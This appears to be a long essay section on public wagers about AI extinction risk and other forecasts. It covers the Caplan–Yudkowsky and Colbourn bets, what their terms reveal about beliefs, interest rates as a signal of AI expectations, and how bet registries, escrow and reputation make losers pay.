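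Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of belief. He had lost two bets in 2016, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. But he added that survival until 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably hope to get from it, which is better evidence of his expectations than the $100.

Sumner asked in the comments how the deal differed from ordinary borrowing, since the end of the world would presumably cancel his mortgage too. He thought the deal made sense only as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record.

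### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made two prepaid bets at much higher implied interest rates. He told Vasco Grilo that he expected AGI within five years and thought it would then be about 90% likely to cause doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms of their bet. Grilo gave PauseAI €10,000, and if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Strictly, nobody would owe Grilo anything if an accident killed Colbourn and all his heirs before then, even if AI had not caused human extinction.

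Grilo had become sceptical of work on extinction risk and wanted more money for animal welfare, so he plans to send the €20,000 to The Humane League, a charity that campaigns for farmed animals. He calculated that shares would return about 20% after inflation over the same period, so the bet would do better if he expected to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn owed, and he expected 90%. Since he thought extinction almost impossible, nearly all of his risk was that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

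Colbourn wanted PauseAI to have the money while it could still make a difference, and people to see that he was serious. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger from AI altogether. Instead, several other effective altruists offered to take Grilo's side for thousands of dollars, and one offered to do so for a six-figure sum.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Colbourn has also accepted Yudkowsky's terms, taking $250 in return for paying $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. If Caplan wins, he will double his money in less than four years this time. He points out that AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so a pessimist should find Caplan's defeat even easier to foresee. However, this bet also leaves far less time for extinction to occur.

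| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if the world survives | Length | Implied real interest | Pessimist needs (r = 2%) | Pessimist needs (r = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% a year | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | About 3.8 years | 20% a year | 46% | 40% |

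If the risk is constant, Yudkowsky's 35% over 13 years is about 3% a year, and Colbourn's 46% in less than four years is about 15% a year. Colbourn's bets are therefore much better evidence of alarm than Yudkowsky's, provided that the assumptions behind the formula hold for Colbourn. Many of Grilo's readers thought that those assumptions did not hold for him.

### Whether the pessimist can gain

The formula assumes that the pessimist spends the money before the world ends. Someone who saves the €10,000 gains nothing from it if the world ends, and loses money if it doesn't. One of Grilo's readers complained that people judge these bets by how much money each side holds rather than by how much each side gets to spend.

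Giving the money to PauseAI counts as using it. But suppose Colbourn also sets aside enough savings to repay Grilo, about €16,700 at a 5% return. Without the bet, he could have given PauseAI €10,000 of those savings and kept €6,700. The table compares the two plans, assuming he invests whatever he keeps.

| | Given to PauseAI in 2024 | Colbourn has in January 2028, if the world survives |
|---|---|---|
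| Bets, and sets aside €16,700 | €10,000 | €0 after repaying Grilo |
| Gives from the same €16,700 | €10,000 | About €8,000 |

The two plans have the same result if the world ends, but if it survives, Colbourn is €8,000 worse off for having bet. The bet is therefore a mistake at any probability of extinction, as one reader wrote ("No beliefs make this rational for Greg"), unless he would repay out of future income or from assets he can't easily sell now.

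Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, suggested that Colbourn instead borrow €10,000 from a bank, give it to PauseAI and repay around €15,000 four years later. The loan would be better for Colbourn than the bet if the world survived and no worse if it didn't, since the bank couldn't collect then either. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and a crash could force him to sell. He also hoped that his start-up and cryptocurrency investments would more than double by 2028.

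That last hope makes Colbourn's acceptance harder to interpret. Anyone who expects to earn more than 21% a year after inflation should want Grilo's money even if they think extinction is impossible. An onlooker would need to know what return Colbourn expects on his investments to infer his probability of extinction from the bet. This is a small version of Cowen's point about portfolios.

Colbourn openly said that his main reason for the bet was publicity. He would count it as a win if it persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he does. One reader thought it "slightly bad" to present a bet as a test of beliefs when the bettor expects to lose money and make up for it in attention. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, since he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay. That estimate is above the formula's 40% threshold, but the formula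 doesn't compare the bet with giving away his own money or taking out a cheaper loan.

### Whether the pessimist will repay

Someone who sincerely expects human extinction may be a bad borrower. In the LessWrong discussion of Jones's post, one commenter pointed out that a person who believes the world will end next year will spend everything by then, so a lender who knows this won't lend to them. Others replied that the borrower could still work to pay off the debt, but might go bankrupt instead.

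Collateral protects the lender, but it often removes the borrower's reason to bet. If she has to lock up $200 of savings to receive $100, she would be better off spending the savings. Gwern suggested using a house as collateral, since its owner can mortgage it and keep living in it. Colbourn, who offered to bet up to $250,000, considered using his house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him the contract would not be enforceable. An escrow account would have tied up the money he wanted to use. In the end, Grilo relied on what he knew of Colbourn's character.

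One commenter worried that someone in Colbourn's position might decide, as the deadline approached, that the money would do more good fighting AI than repaying a debt. Colbourn answered that "this kind of attitude" had caused the danger. He clearly means to pay, but the possibility of default also makes a stranger's acceptance weaker evidence that they expect extinction. A fraudster would accept the terms whatever they believed about AI. If a pessimist taking Caplan's 2026 terms privately thinks there is a 20% chance they won't repay even if the world survives, their break-even probability of extinction at r = 5% falls from 40% to 25%.

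For small sums, forgetfulness may be a bigger risk than fraud. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

### Yudkowsky's earlier bets

Yudkowsky made two prepaid bets before the one with Caplan, and LessWrong's registry records their terms. In 2012 a user called MixedNuts paid him $100. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form, most people have not uploaded their minds to computers, and disease, old age, work and natural birth all persist. The implied interest rate is 0.7% a year after inflation. Anyone who can earn 2% after inflation would profit from taking Yudkowsky's side even if they were certain to lose the bet, because $100 would grow to over $700 in a century. Yudkowsky would also win if a benevolent AI abolished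 disease, so the bet doesn't show whether he expected a disaster.

In the 2008 bet, a user called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI "without paying any attention to Friendliness" and the world doesn't end. Yudkowsky used "Friendliness" to mean that an AI has goals that are good for people. The bet has no deadline, so it depends less on when superintelligence arrives than on whether it is deadly, which is what the two disagreed about.

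Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky breaks even if there is a 1% chance that he will have to pay. Someone certain that superintelligence would arrive without anyone having tried to make it safe would need to put the chance of surviving it below 1% to expect a profit. If payment came 30 years after the bet, a 5% return would raise that threshold to about 4%. But Yudkowsky could also have accepted because he thought such an AI unlikely to appear in his lifetime, or because he found it amusing to bet $10 over an argument. The leading AI companies also all pay some attention to safety, so under the bet's wording, a superintelligence from one of them might leave everyone alive without settling the bet.

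### Should pessimists be in debt?

Caplan ended his post about Colbourn by accusing AI doomers in general of not taking their own view seriously. If they did, he thought, they would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy the last few years, but he had never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing." One of Jones's readers had raised the same issue about survivalists in 2012. If society were about to collapse, they should be buying remote land with huge mortgages, and the reader wondered whether their lack of debt meant they were hedging their bets.

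Lenders limit how much anyone can borrow, as Colbourn found, but enormous debts would be unwise even if credit were generous. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year, thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die before next year, and can take out an interest-free loan. As with Ana and her café, doubling her spending halves the value to her of an extra dollar. Her best choice is to borrow $20,000, a third of her income, so that she spends $80,000 this year and has $40,000 to live on next year if she survives. If she borrowed more, the extra spending would be worth less to her this year, and repaying it would be harder on her next year.

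Most AI pessimists expect a smaller annual risk, and real lenders charge interest. Suppose someone who would otherwise spend the same amount each year can borrow at 8% after inflation and save at 2%. Borrowing makes sense only if they put the annual risk of extinction above about 7%, since they repay $1.08 for each dollar only if they survive. Saving less makes sense if they put the risk above about 2%. A person who expects a 35% chance of extinction over 13 years falls between the two, so they should run down their savings but stay out of debt. Whether pessimists still pay into their pensions is therefore a fairer test than whether they borrow.

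Many pessimists would also rather spend money on preventing extinction than on enjoying themselves. This only partly answers the accusation, because someone who expects little time to be left has a reason to borrow for that purpose too. Colbourn did roughly this when he had Grilo pay PauseAI. But the campaign can succeed only if the world survives, and in that case a campaigner who defaulted on large debts would damage the cause.

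People who are certain the world will soon end sometimes give up money because of that belief. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, predicted that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011, followed by months of horror. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Camping's followers sincerely believed this. In the two weeks before the date, they offered people leaving his Bible study $5 now or a larger amount, up to $500, in four weeks.

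Of the 23 followers in the final sample, 22 preferred the $5 to every later amount, including $500. Among 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who expect the Second Coming but don't claim to know the date, the median person was willing to wait for $7. If the followers were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, $500 in four weeks should have been worth about $357 to them now. Their choice of $5 instead implies that they gave the prophecy at least a 98.6% probability of being true.

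This experiment is a much cleaner test than any of the AI bets. The choices were private, so nobody could gain from publicity, and nobody had to trust a believer to repay anything. Four weeks was too short for investment returns to matter. The experiment supports Caplan's assumption that sincere doomsday beliefs affect what people do with money, at least when the believers are nearly certain and the date is close. It gives less support to his accusation, since someone who thinks extinction is 35% likely by 2030 still has to plan mainly for survival.

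### Interest rates as a bet on AI

If enough people expected AI to transform the world soon, market interest rates should rise. People who expect to die soon, or to become very rich, have little reason to save. Fewer people would then be willing to lend, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea into a way to measure what investors believe.

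In a blog version of the argument, Chow and colleagues summarise it in a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to a mix of lean and rich years. The term ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, including for the chance of dying. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A higher chance of extinction raises ρ. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, a lender needs a 100% return to break even, because half the time nobody will be there to repay.

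They then put a well-known forecast of AI progress into a fuller model, assuming a 15% chance that transformative AI would kill everyone and 30% annual growth if it didn't. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added about 13 percentage points to real interest rates. They concluded that investors either didn't expect it soon or were badly wrong, in which case anyone who did expect it soon could make money by betting that rates would rise.

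However, we can't infer from interest rates how dangerous investors think AI is, because people have little reason to save whether they expect abundance or death. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the interest rate in their model rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", much as Trammell does with his example of Mongol horses. Other critics doubt that pessimists can move the market. An investor who bets on rising interest rates profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the winnings. If the catastrophe comes without warning, the investor loses money until it happens. Individuals can save less instead, but one person's extra spending hardly affects the price of government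 bonds.

Chow and colleagues accept that a sudden catastrophe could come before the market corrected itself, but reply that this would require both a very fast takeoff and investors who were unusually blind to the risk. That scenario is still close to what Yudkowsky expected in his debate with Christiano, so low interest rates are weak evidence against his view. Christiano expected more gradual change, so he had more reason to think that rates would rise before a catastrophe. Chow and colleagues report that he had publicly described betting against 30-year government bonds, a bet on short timelines that can pay off before any catastrophe.

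Later evidence has complicated the theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, with the falls concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, although the simple theory predicts that this would raise yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats the fall as a puzzle. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron doubt the conventional explanation that investors had lowered their expectations of growth.

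One possible reason is fear of a disaster that people would survive. Chow and colleagues note that such risks can lower interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves. People who expect AI to take their jobs, unlike those who expect it to kill them, have a reason to buy safe bonds. If investors worry about both, the effects on interest rates could partly cancel out.

### Reading a probability from the terms

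A prepaid bet could reveal a more extreme belief if the pessimist promised to repay more. On Caplan's 2026 dates and at r = 5%, promising to repay $500 for $250 requires believing that extinction is more than 40% likely, while promising $3,000 would require a probability of about 90%. Colbourn put the probability at roughly 50%, so he could consistently refuse to make the larger promise. The larger promise would also be harder to enforce.

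Even then, onlookers could infer the pessimist's probability of extinction only if he would spend the money before the predicted extinction, had no cheaper way to borrow, fully intended to repay and wanted nothing else from the bet. Yudkowsky was partly joking and Colbourn wanted publicity, so neither man's bets meet these conditions. Colbourn's statement that he thinks there is about a 50% chance he will never have to repay is better evidence of his beliefs than either of his contracts. The bets are good evidence of what the optimists believed, because Caplan and Grilo would probably not have paid in advance unless they expected the world to survive and the debtor to be able to repay.

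The results of these bets will provide little evidence about whose judgment to trust. Suppose an onlooker in 2017 trusted Caplan and Yudkowsky equally, and believed Yudkowsky gave extinction by 2030 a 35% chance. If the world survives, the onlooker should raise their probability that Caplan was the better guide from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 61%. Caplan will also have two more wins on his list, but both will come from the same event. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to record a win for Yudkowsky or Colbourn.

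## Where bets are recorded and what makes people pay

Caplan's 2017 bet with Yudkowsky depends on a blog post and the two men's memories. Nobody is holding the $200 or responsible for settling a disagreement about the terms in 2030. Most public bets on AI are much like this. A more reliable arrangement requires deciding who holds the money, who judges the result, who keeps the record online, and what happens if the loser doesn't pay.

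| Record | Who holds the money | Who judges | Who keeps the page | If the loser won't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Bets | The Long Now Foundation | The bettors if they agree, otherwise the foundation | The foundation | Both sides have already paid |
| LessWrong's registry | Nobody | The bettors | Volunteers | The winner can complain publicly |
| A personal list | Nobody | The bettors | One of the bettors | The winner can complain publicly |
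| Metaculus | Forecasters stake nothing | The site | The site | Nobody owes anything |
| Manifold | The site, mostly in play money | Usually whoever wrote the question | The site | The site has already taken the stake |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Speakers stake nothing | The site | The site | Nobody owes anything |

### Long Bets

The Long Now Foundation, a Californian charity that promotes long-term thinking, opened Long Bets in 2002. Under its rules, anyone can pay $50 to publish a prediction under their real name. The prediction must matter to society or science and look at least two years ahead. If the predictor accepts a challenger, both immediately donate the same amount, at least $200, to the foundation, which invests the money and keeps half of the growth. The rest of the money eventually goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The bettors settle the bet themselves if both are alive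 and agree on who won. Otherwise, the foundation decides.

The loser can't default under these rules, but the winner has to trust the foundation, which says it can't legally guarantee that the money will reach the winner's charity. The foundation has kept its pages online so far. In 2011 Keith bet Haughey $1,000 that the web address of their bet would no longer work eleven years later, and he lost (Keith and Haughey 2011).

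Few people have used the site. By February 2017 it had recorded 29 bets, nine of which had finished, according to Gwern in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. The open bets were worth about $1.04 million, but $1 million of that was a single bet in which Warren Buffett backed the S&P 500 against a selection of hedge funds. Buffett and his opponent put their stakes into government bonds instead of leaving them with Long Bets, and later exchanged the bonds for shares in Buffett's company. Kevin Kelly, who helped to found the site, writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008) that both sides made an immediate contribution to the foundation.

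Gwern argues that the foundation should wind Long Bets down, partly because all its bets must be at even odds, which rules out a bet between someone who gives an event a 60% chance and someone who gives it 90%. His other main complaint is the poor return. He guesses that the foundation's cautious fund earns 3% a year, when shares might earn 7%. Suppose you could either bet your money or invest it in shares and give it to your charity later. If your chance of winning is p and the bet lasts t years, the charity should expect more from the bet only when

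2p(1.03)ᵗ > (1.07)ᵗ.

You would need to be 54% sure for a two-year bet and 73% sure for a ten-year bet. Beyond about 18 years, the charity would do better with the shares even if you were certain to win.

In spring 2017 Gwern offered to bet against four of the site's predictions, including one that people would be able to teleport clothing and books by 2020. Only one of the four predictors began to negotiate. Predictors pay to publish but don't have to accept a challenge. By Gwern's count, false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one among those that had expired.

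Gwern's arithmetic is persuasive for someone who mainly wants to fund a charity, but it matters less to someone who wants a judge and a public page that will last for decades. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who has used several ways of holding long bets, calculates in *Long Term Bets* that the foundation's share on two minimum stakes is $165 over 30 years, or $5.50 a year, assuming a 4% return after inflation. Brynjolfsson and Gordon chose Long Bets for their wager on productivity after Gwern had called it a failure. If the site stays open, Gwern recommends that the foundation allow other odds and buy an index fund, and it could do both without losing any of the site's advantages.

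### Kurzweil against Kapor

The first bet on the site, *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002), is still open. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicts that no machine will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bets that one will. The $20,000 pot will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, or to Kurzweil's own foundation.

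In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with people and with a computer and try to tell which is which. Kapor argued that people learn mostly from having bodies, senses and feelings, so judges would be able to identify a machine that had learned from books. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially, and he expected scientists to learn how the brain works by scanning it in ever finer detail.

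Alan Turing left most details of the test open, so the two men had to write their own rules, which also appear in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Three judges each interview four candidates, three humans and one computer, for two hours per candidate. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three humans.

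Even an AI that judges couldn't tell from a human would often fail the ranking test. If the judges ranked the candidates at random and each called only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the AI would pass both tests 56% of the time, because the ranking test requires it to seem at least as human as most of the humans. A session has at least three of these trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, this AI would pass at least one of three 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three 18% of the time.

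A committee will have to fill this gap. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name someone to sit in their place, and those two members choose a third. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints a person who shares his views. Any member can call a test before 2029 if they raise the money for it.

Barnett (2020) posted *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* on Metaculus, where 525 forecasters have given Kurzweil an 85% chance. Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* have given him 60%. That market pays out for Kurzweil only if the foundation announces that he has won, so its traders are also betting on what the committee and the foundation will do.

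Long Bets requires both sides to publish their reasons, so if Kurzweil wins, readers will be able to credit him with the date without concluding that he foresaw how it would happen. He expected machines to read all human literature, but only after engineers had copied the brain's design, whereas today's chatbots learned mainly from enormous amounts of text, with little help from brain scans. Readers will also be able to see that Kapor underestimated how much a machine could learn from books.

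### Rees against Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 at stake. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes a passage from Rees's book *Our Final Hour* that describes a $1,000 bet on a million deaths.

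Covid passed both thresholds, but the terms excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. In a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men explain that they agreed by email to wait for better evidence. They admitted that the bet might never be settled.

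In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a way to settle their bet. Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) says in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, that they borrowed this test from Metaculus because their own terms were too vague. The Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved to no, so Pinker won.

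Matt Ridley, a science writer who thinks the virus probably came from the laboratory, complained shortly before the deadline that the wrong man was about to win. His main evidence is that the Wuhan scientists had been involved in a plan to put a particular genetic sequence into this type of bat virus, and that a virus with that sequence appeared in the same city a year later. He also said that one of the 11 agencies had been abolished, that the Chinese agency and the World Health Organization would never blame a Chinese laboratory, and that the rest had taken no position.

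Pinker told Ridley that he now put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, so he won the bet while believing he had probably been wrong about the event. His win should hardly have changed anyone's mind about Covid's origin, and he accepts that it doesn't answer the scientific question. Suppose an onlooker also put the chance of a leak at 60%, and thought that even after a real leak there was only a 5% chance of two agencies saying so in time. When the deadline passed, the onlooker's estimate should have fallen only to about 59%.

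The two men could have asked the Long Now Foundation to decide, but its staff have no special knowledge of where viruses come from. A panel of experts might have done better, if the two men could have agreed on one. Rootclaim, a group that offers to bet $100,000 on its analyses of disputed questions, uses judges both sides accept when no future event will settle the question. Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* reports that Rootclaim and the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch had spent a year trying to choose judges.

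### Lists without a banker

Gwern, Yudkowsky and several other LessWrong users have edited *Bets Registry*, the forum's list of its members' bets. It has six entries and was last updated in May 2022. Four are Yudkowsky's, but his 2017 bet with Caplan is missing, as are the bets on seven AI milestones that Barnett and Besiroglu made on LessWrong itself. Three of the listed bets have come due. The page gives results for two of them and doesn't record whether anyone paid. It is therefore a very incomplete guide to a member's betting record.

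One entry is a $3,000 bet between Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox about what kind of AI will dominate. Hanson has long argued that the first machines to match people may be "ems", software copies of particular human brains. The alternative is AI that engineers design from scratch. The bet comes due once non-biological general intelligence has most of the world's computing power, however long that takes. The stake is linked to the S&P 500, which avoids Gwern's objection to Long Bets, because the bettors don't give up stock market returns while they wait.

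The registry labels its wording an informal summary and refers readers to LessWrong and Overcoming Bias for the exact terms. Those terms would need to cover AI that engineers designed partly by copying the brain, and name someone to measure who or what is using the world's computers. If no such AI appears in the bettors' lifetimes, their heirs may have to settle the bet.

Personal lists like Caplan's are usually more complete, because the owner cares about the record. They also show how informal these agreements can be. Nintil's list includes a $100 bet on whether air pollution impairs thinking, which both sides dropped because they had defined it too loosely. Another bet concerns what people will do with the solution to the dark matter puzzle, so it could run for more than 40 years. The loser will choose whether to pay $1,000 adjusted for inflation, 0.6 ounces of gold, or a tenth of the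 lower earner's wages. These options protect the bettors against a collapse of the dollar, but the winner should expect to receive whichever is worth least.

One LessWrong user built a site where people can attach open bets to what they write. For example, if Alice is 60% sure of something and willing to lose up to $50, she can post a link with those terms, and Bob, who doubts her, can stake $20 against her $30. The site later emails Alice to ask what happened and works out who owes what, but they have to settle up themselves. The creator advised betting only with people you trust. The Effective Altruism Forum has a betting tag for posts in which people make or discuss public bets, though the tag is described as provisional.

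### Forecasting sites

Metaculus gave the bet between Rees and Pinker a precise question, a deadline and an outside judge, which the two had failed to write into it. Its forecasts on Caplan's bets also show how likely other people think he is to win, which his own list of stakes doesn't. But Metaculus can't make Caplan or his opponents pay.

Manifold already holds traders' stakes, so it can collect from losers automatically. It works less well for questions that take years to resolve. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) describes a Manifold market that gave AI a 30% chance of wiping out humanity before 2030, and attributes the figure to the cost of locking up capital. A trader who was certain of survival could have paid 70 cents for each dollar due in a little over six years, a return of about 6% a year, which is no better than shares might earn. Confident optimists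 therefore had little reason to push the price down, and reading it as a 30% probability would have been misleading.

The AI Forecast Ledger grades public statements whether or not the speaker wants it to, so it covers people who would never agree to a bet. The ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to the numbered predictions they bear on and archives each story in case the page later changes or disappears. In October 2026, for example, it attached a study of AI coding agents to a prediction that AI would write 90% of code. However, nobody on the ledger agreed to its wording, so a speaker who gets a bad grade can always say they meant something else.

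### Escrow or reputation

Most bettors could put their stakes in escrow, but few do because of the cost. Suppose two people bet $100 each at even odds for five years, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If the escrow account pays no interest while shares earn 7% a year, escrow costs each of them about $40 in lost returns. Without escrow, a bettor loses $100 to default only if they win and the other person doesn't pay, so escrow is worth having only if the chance of default is above 80%. For a one-year bet the threshold is 14%, and beyond about six years this kind of escrow is never worth it. Holding the stakes in an index fund would avoid most of the cost, but setting that up is a lot of work for a $100 bet.

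Bettors rely on reputation instead. A self-interested loser will pay if the debt is smaller than the harm they would suffer if people learned of the default, multiplied by the chance that people find out. If a blogger would lose $20,000 worth of goodwill, and there is a 90% chance that the winner would tell everyone, it makes sense to pay any debt below $18,000. Most public bets are for far less than that. Many losers also pay because they promised to. In Econlib (2024), a blogger says that a man named Chris contacted him to pay a bet the blogger had forgotten. While writing the post, the blogger reread the terms and found a clause under which Chris owed nothing.

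This arrangement is less reliable for large sums, because the loser may value the money more than a good name. The parties to the $300,000 growth bet are relying on reputation anyway. Alexander gives an encouraging example in *Open Thread 446*, from August 2026. He reports winning $250,000 by betting that new evidence over two years would not lead polls of top forecasters to favor a laboratory leak as the origin of Covid. He writes that everyone involved behaved honourably. The losing side has stayed anonymous, so fear of public disgrace can't have been the reason. The people who arranged the bet presumably knew who lost, and their opinion may have been enough.

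Reputation also becomes a weaker motive to pay over time. After twenty years the winner may have lost touch with the loser, and the loser may have retired and stopped caring what readers think. If the loser dies, that motive disappears, because the heirs' reputations don't depend on a bet they didn't make. A court may not enforce the bet either. Long Bets handles death much better than a private agreement can because it already holds the money. If the winner is dead and the chosen charity has closed, the foundation picks the closest substitute.

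How long a bettor has used a name and how many people value it matter more than whether it is the bettor's legal name. Gwern has written under that pseudonym for many years and would lose a great deal by defaulting, even though most readers don't know who he is. Someone who opened an account last week could abandon it and lose nothing.

Named cases of default are hard to find. The blogger who heard from Chris told him he might be surprised by how many people had reneged on such bets, but didn't name them. The public record probably makes bettors look more reliable than they are, because a winner may not want to embarrass a friend over $50, and someone who defaulted has no reason to add the bet to a list.

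Reputation can't enforce a debt when onlookers disagree about who owes it. Caplan and Raphael Franck bet on French riots and terrorism, and Franck claimed to have won. Caplan complained on Econlib that Franck had counted the 150 people who died when a Germanwings pilot deliberately crashed his airliner, and had classed 49 of 50 people killed by French police as rioters. At least one reader of Caplan's later Econlib post (2018) thought Caplan had lost. A loser who sincerely believes he won can refuse to pay with a clear conscience, and much of his audience may agree with him. For a small bet between people who trust each other, a named judge is therefore usually more useful than escrow.

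## How often people prominent in the AI risk debate have bet and paid

Reputation can make a loser pay only if other people can find out what happened. This is hard to find out even for the best-known people in the AI debate, because nobody seems to have published a complete list of their bets. The count below starts from nineteen names, chosen before the counting began so that the selection wouldn't favor keen bettors over people who never bet.

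Thirteen of the nineteen warn about AI risk, build advanced AI, or both. They are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Christiano, Karnofsky, MacAskill, Daniel Kokotajlo (who leads the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and four founders of AI companies: Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The six sceptics are Caplan, Hanson, Marcus and the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

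The count includes bets on any subject that one of the parties or a journalist has made public. The search by name covered only eight people: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kokotajlo, MacAskill, Musk, Caplan, Hanson and Marcus. Nobody looked for bets by the people marked "Not searched". Karnofsky has an entry only because Caplan described their bet.

| Person | Offered | Accepted | Refused or unanswered | Due | Paid after losing |
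|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2 | 6 for money, 1 without | More UFO bets at 150:1 | 3, of which he lost 2 | 1 paid, 1 unrecorded |
| Christiano | 1 | 1 without money | None found | 1, which he lost | Owed nothing |
| Kokotajlo | Standing offer to critics | 3, two of them with colleagues | Number unpublished | None found | – |
| Karnofsky | Not searched | 1 | Not searched | None found | – |
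| MacAskill | None found | 1 | None found | None found | – |
| Musk | None found | 1 | 2 | 1, which he lost | No reply, according to his opponent |
| Caplan | Many | 23 settled, at least 7 open | Not counted | 23, all of which he won | Owed nothing |
| Hanson | 1 | 2 | None found | None found | – |
| Marcus | 2 | 1 | None found | None found | – |
| Soares, Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, LeCun, Narayanan, Kapoor | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

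Hanson has two bets, the one with Fox about ems and one with Caplan about aliens, which Hanson proposed in 2021. He has a third if Kling is right about who joined the growth bet. Under the terms on Econlib (2021), Caplan judges the alien bet himself. He would prefer to see the aliens in person but would accept technology he can't imagine humans making, or long, high-quality video that several respected news outlets have confirmed. If either man dies before the bet is settled, Caplan's heirs keep the money. Caplan says Hanson accepts these terms because they are best friends.

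### Yudkowsky's bets on physics, fiction and UFOs

In November 2009 Yudkowsky predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, which their theory needed to explain why other particles have mass. He doubted that modern physics was good enough to predict an undetected field, and invited people to offer him odds. Rolf Andreassen, a particle physicist, bet him $25 at even odds that the 2014 *Review of Particle Physics* would include evidence for the Higgs at five sigma, the field's usual standard for a discovery. Andreassen called the bet more of a hedge than a statement of belief. If the Higgs didn't exist, the puzzle would be well worth $25 to him, and if it did, he would have shown that his field knew better than an outsider.

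Physicists announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, and Yudkowsky lost his bet. Neither LessWrong's registry nor the forum thread *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson* records whether he paid. The poster who started the thread had heard that the forum was too tribal to discuss its founder's mistakes and wanted to prove otherwise. Readers voted the thread down, and the poster later admitted to having been wrong about them. One reader argued that losing an even-odds bet outside his field hardly counted against Yudkowsky.

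Yudkowsky also bet Gwern that his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, would win the Hugo Award for Best Novel, a leading science fiction prize, between 2013 and 2017. Yudkowsky asked for 20:1 odds. Gwern said he was poor and could risk no more than about $100, so Yudkowsky put up $5. The book didn't win, and Gwern reported that Yudkowsky paid the $5.

These two losses are weak evidence of bad judgment. To break even on average, Yudkowsky needed about a 5% chance of winning the Hugo bet, at 20:1, and a 50% chance of winning the Higgs bet. Someone with exactly those chances would lose both bets 48% of the time.

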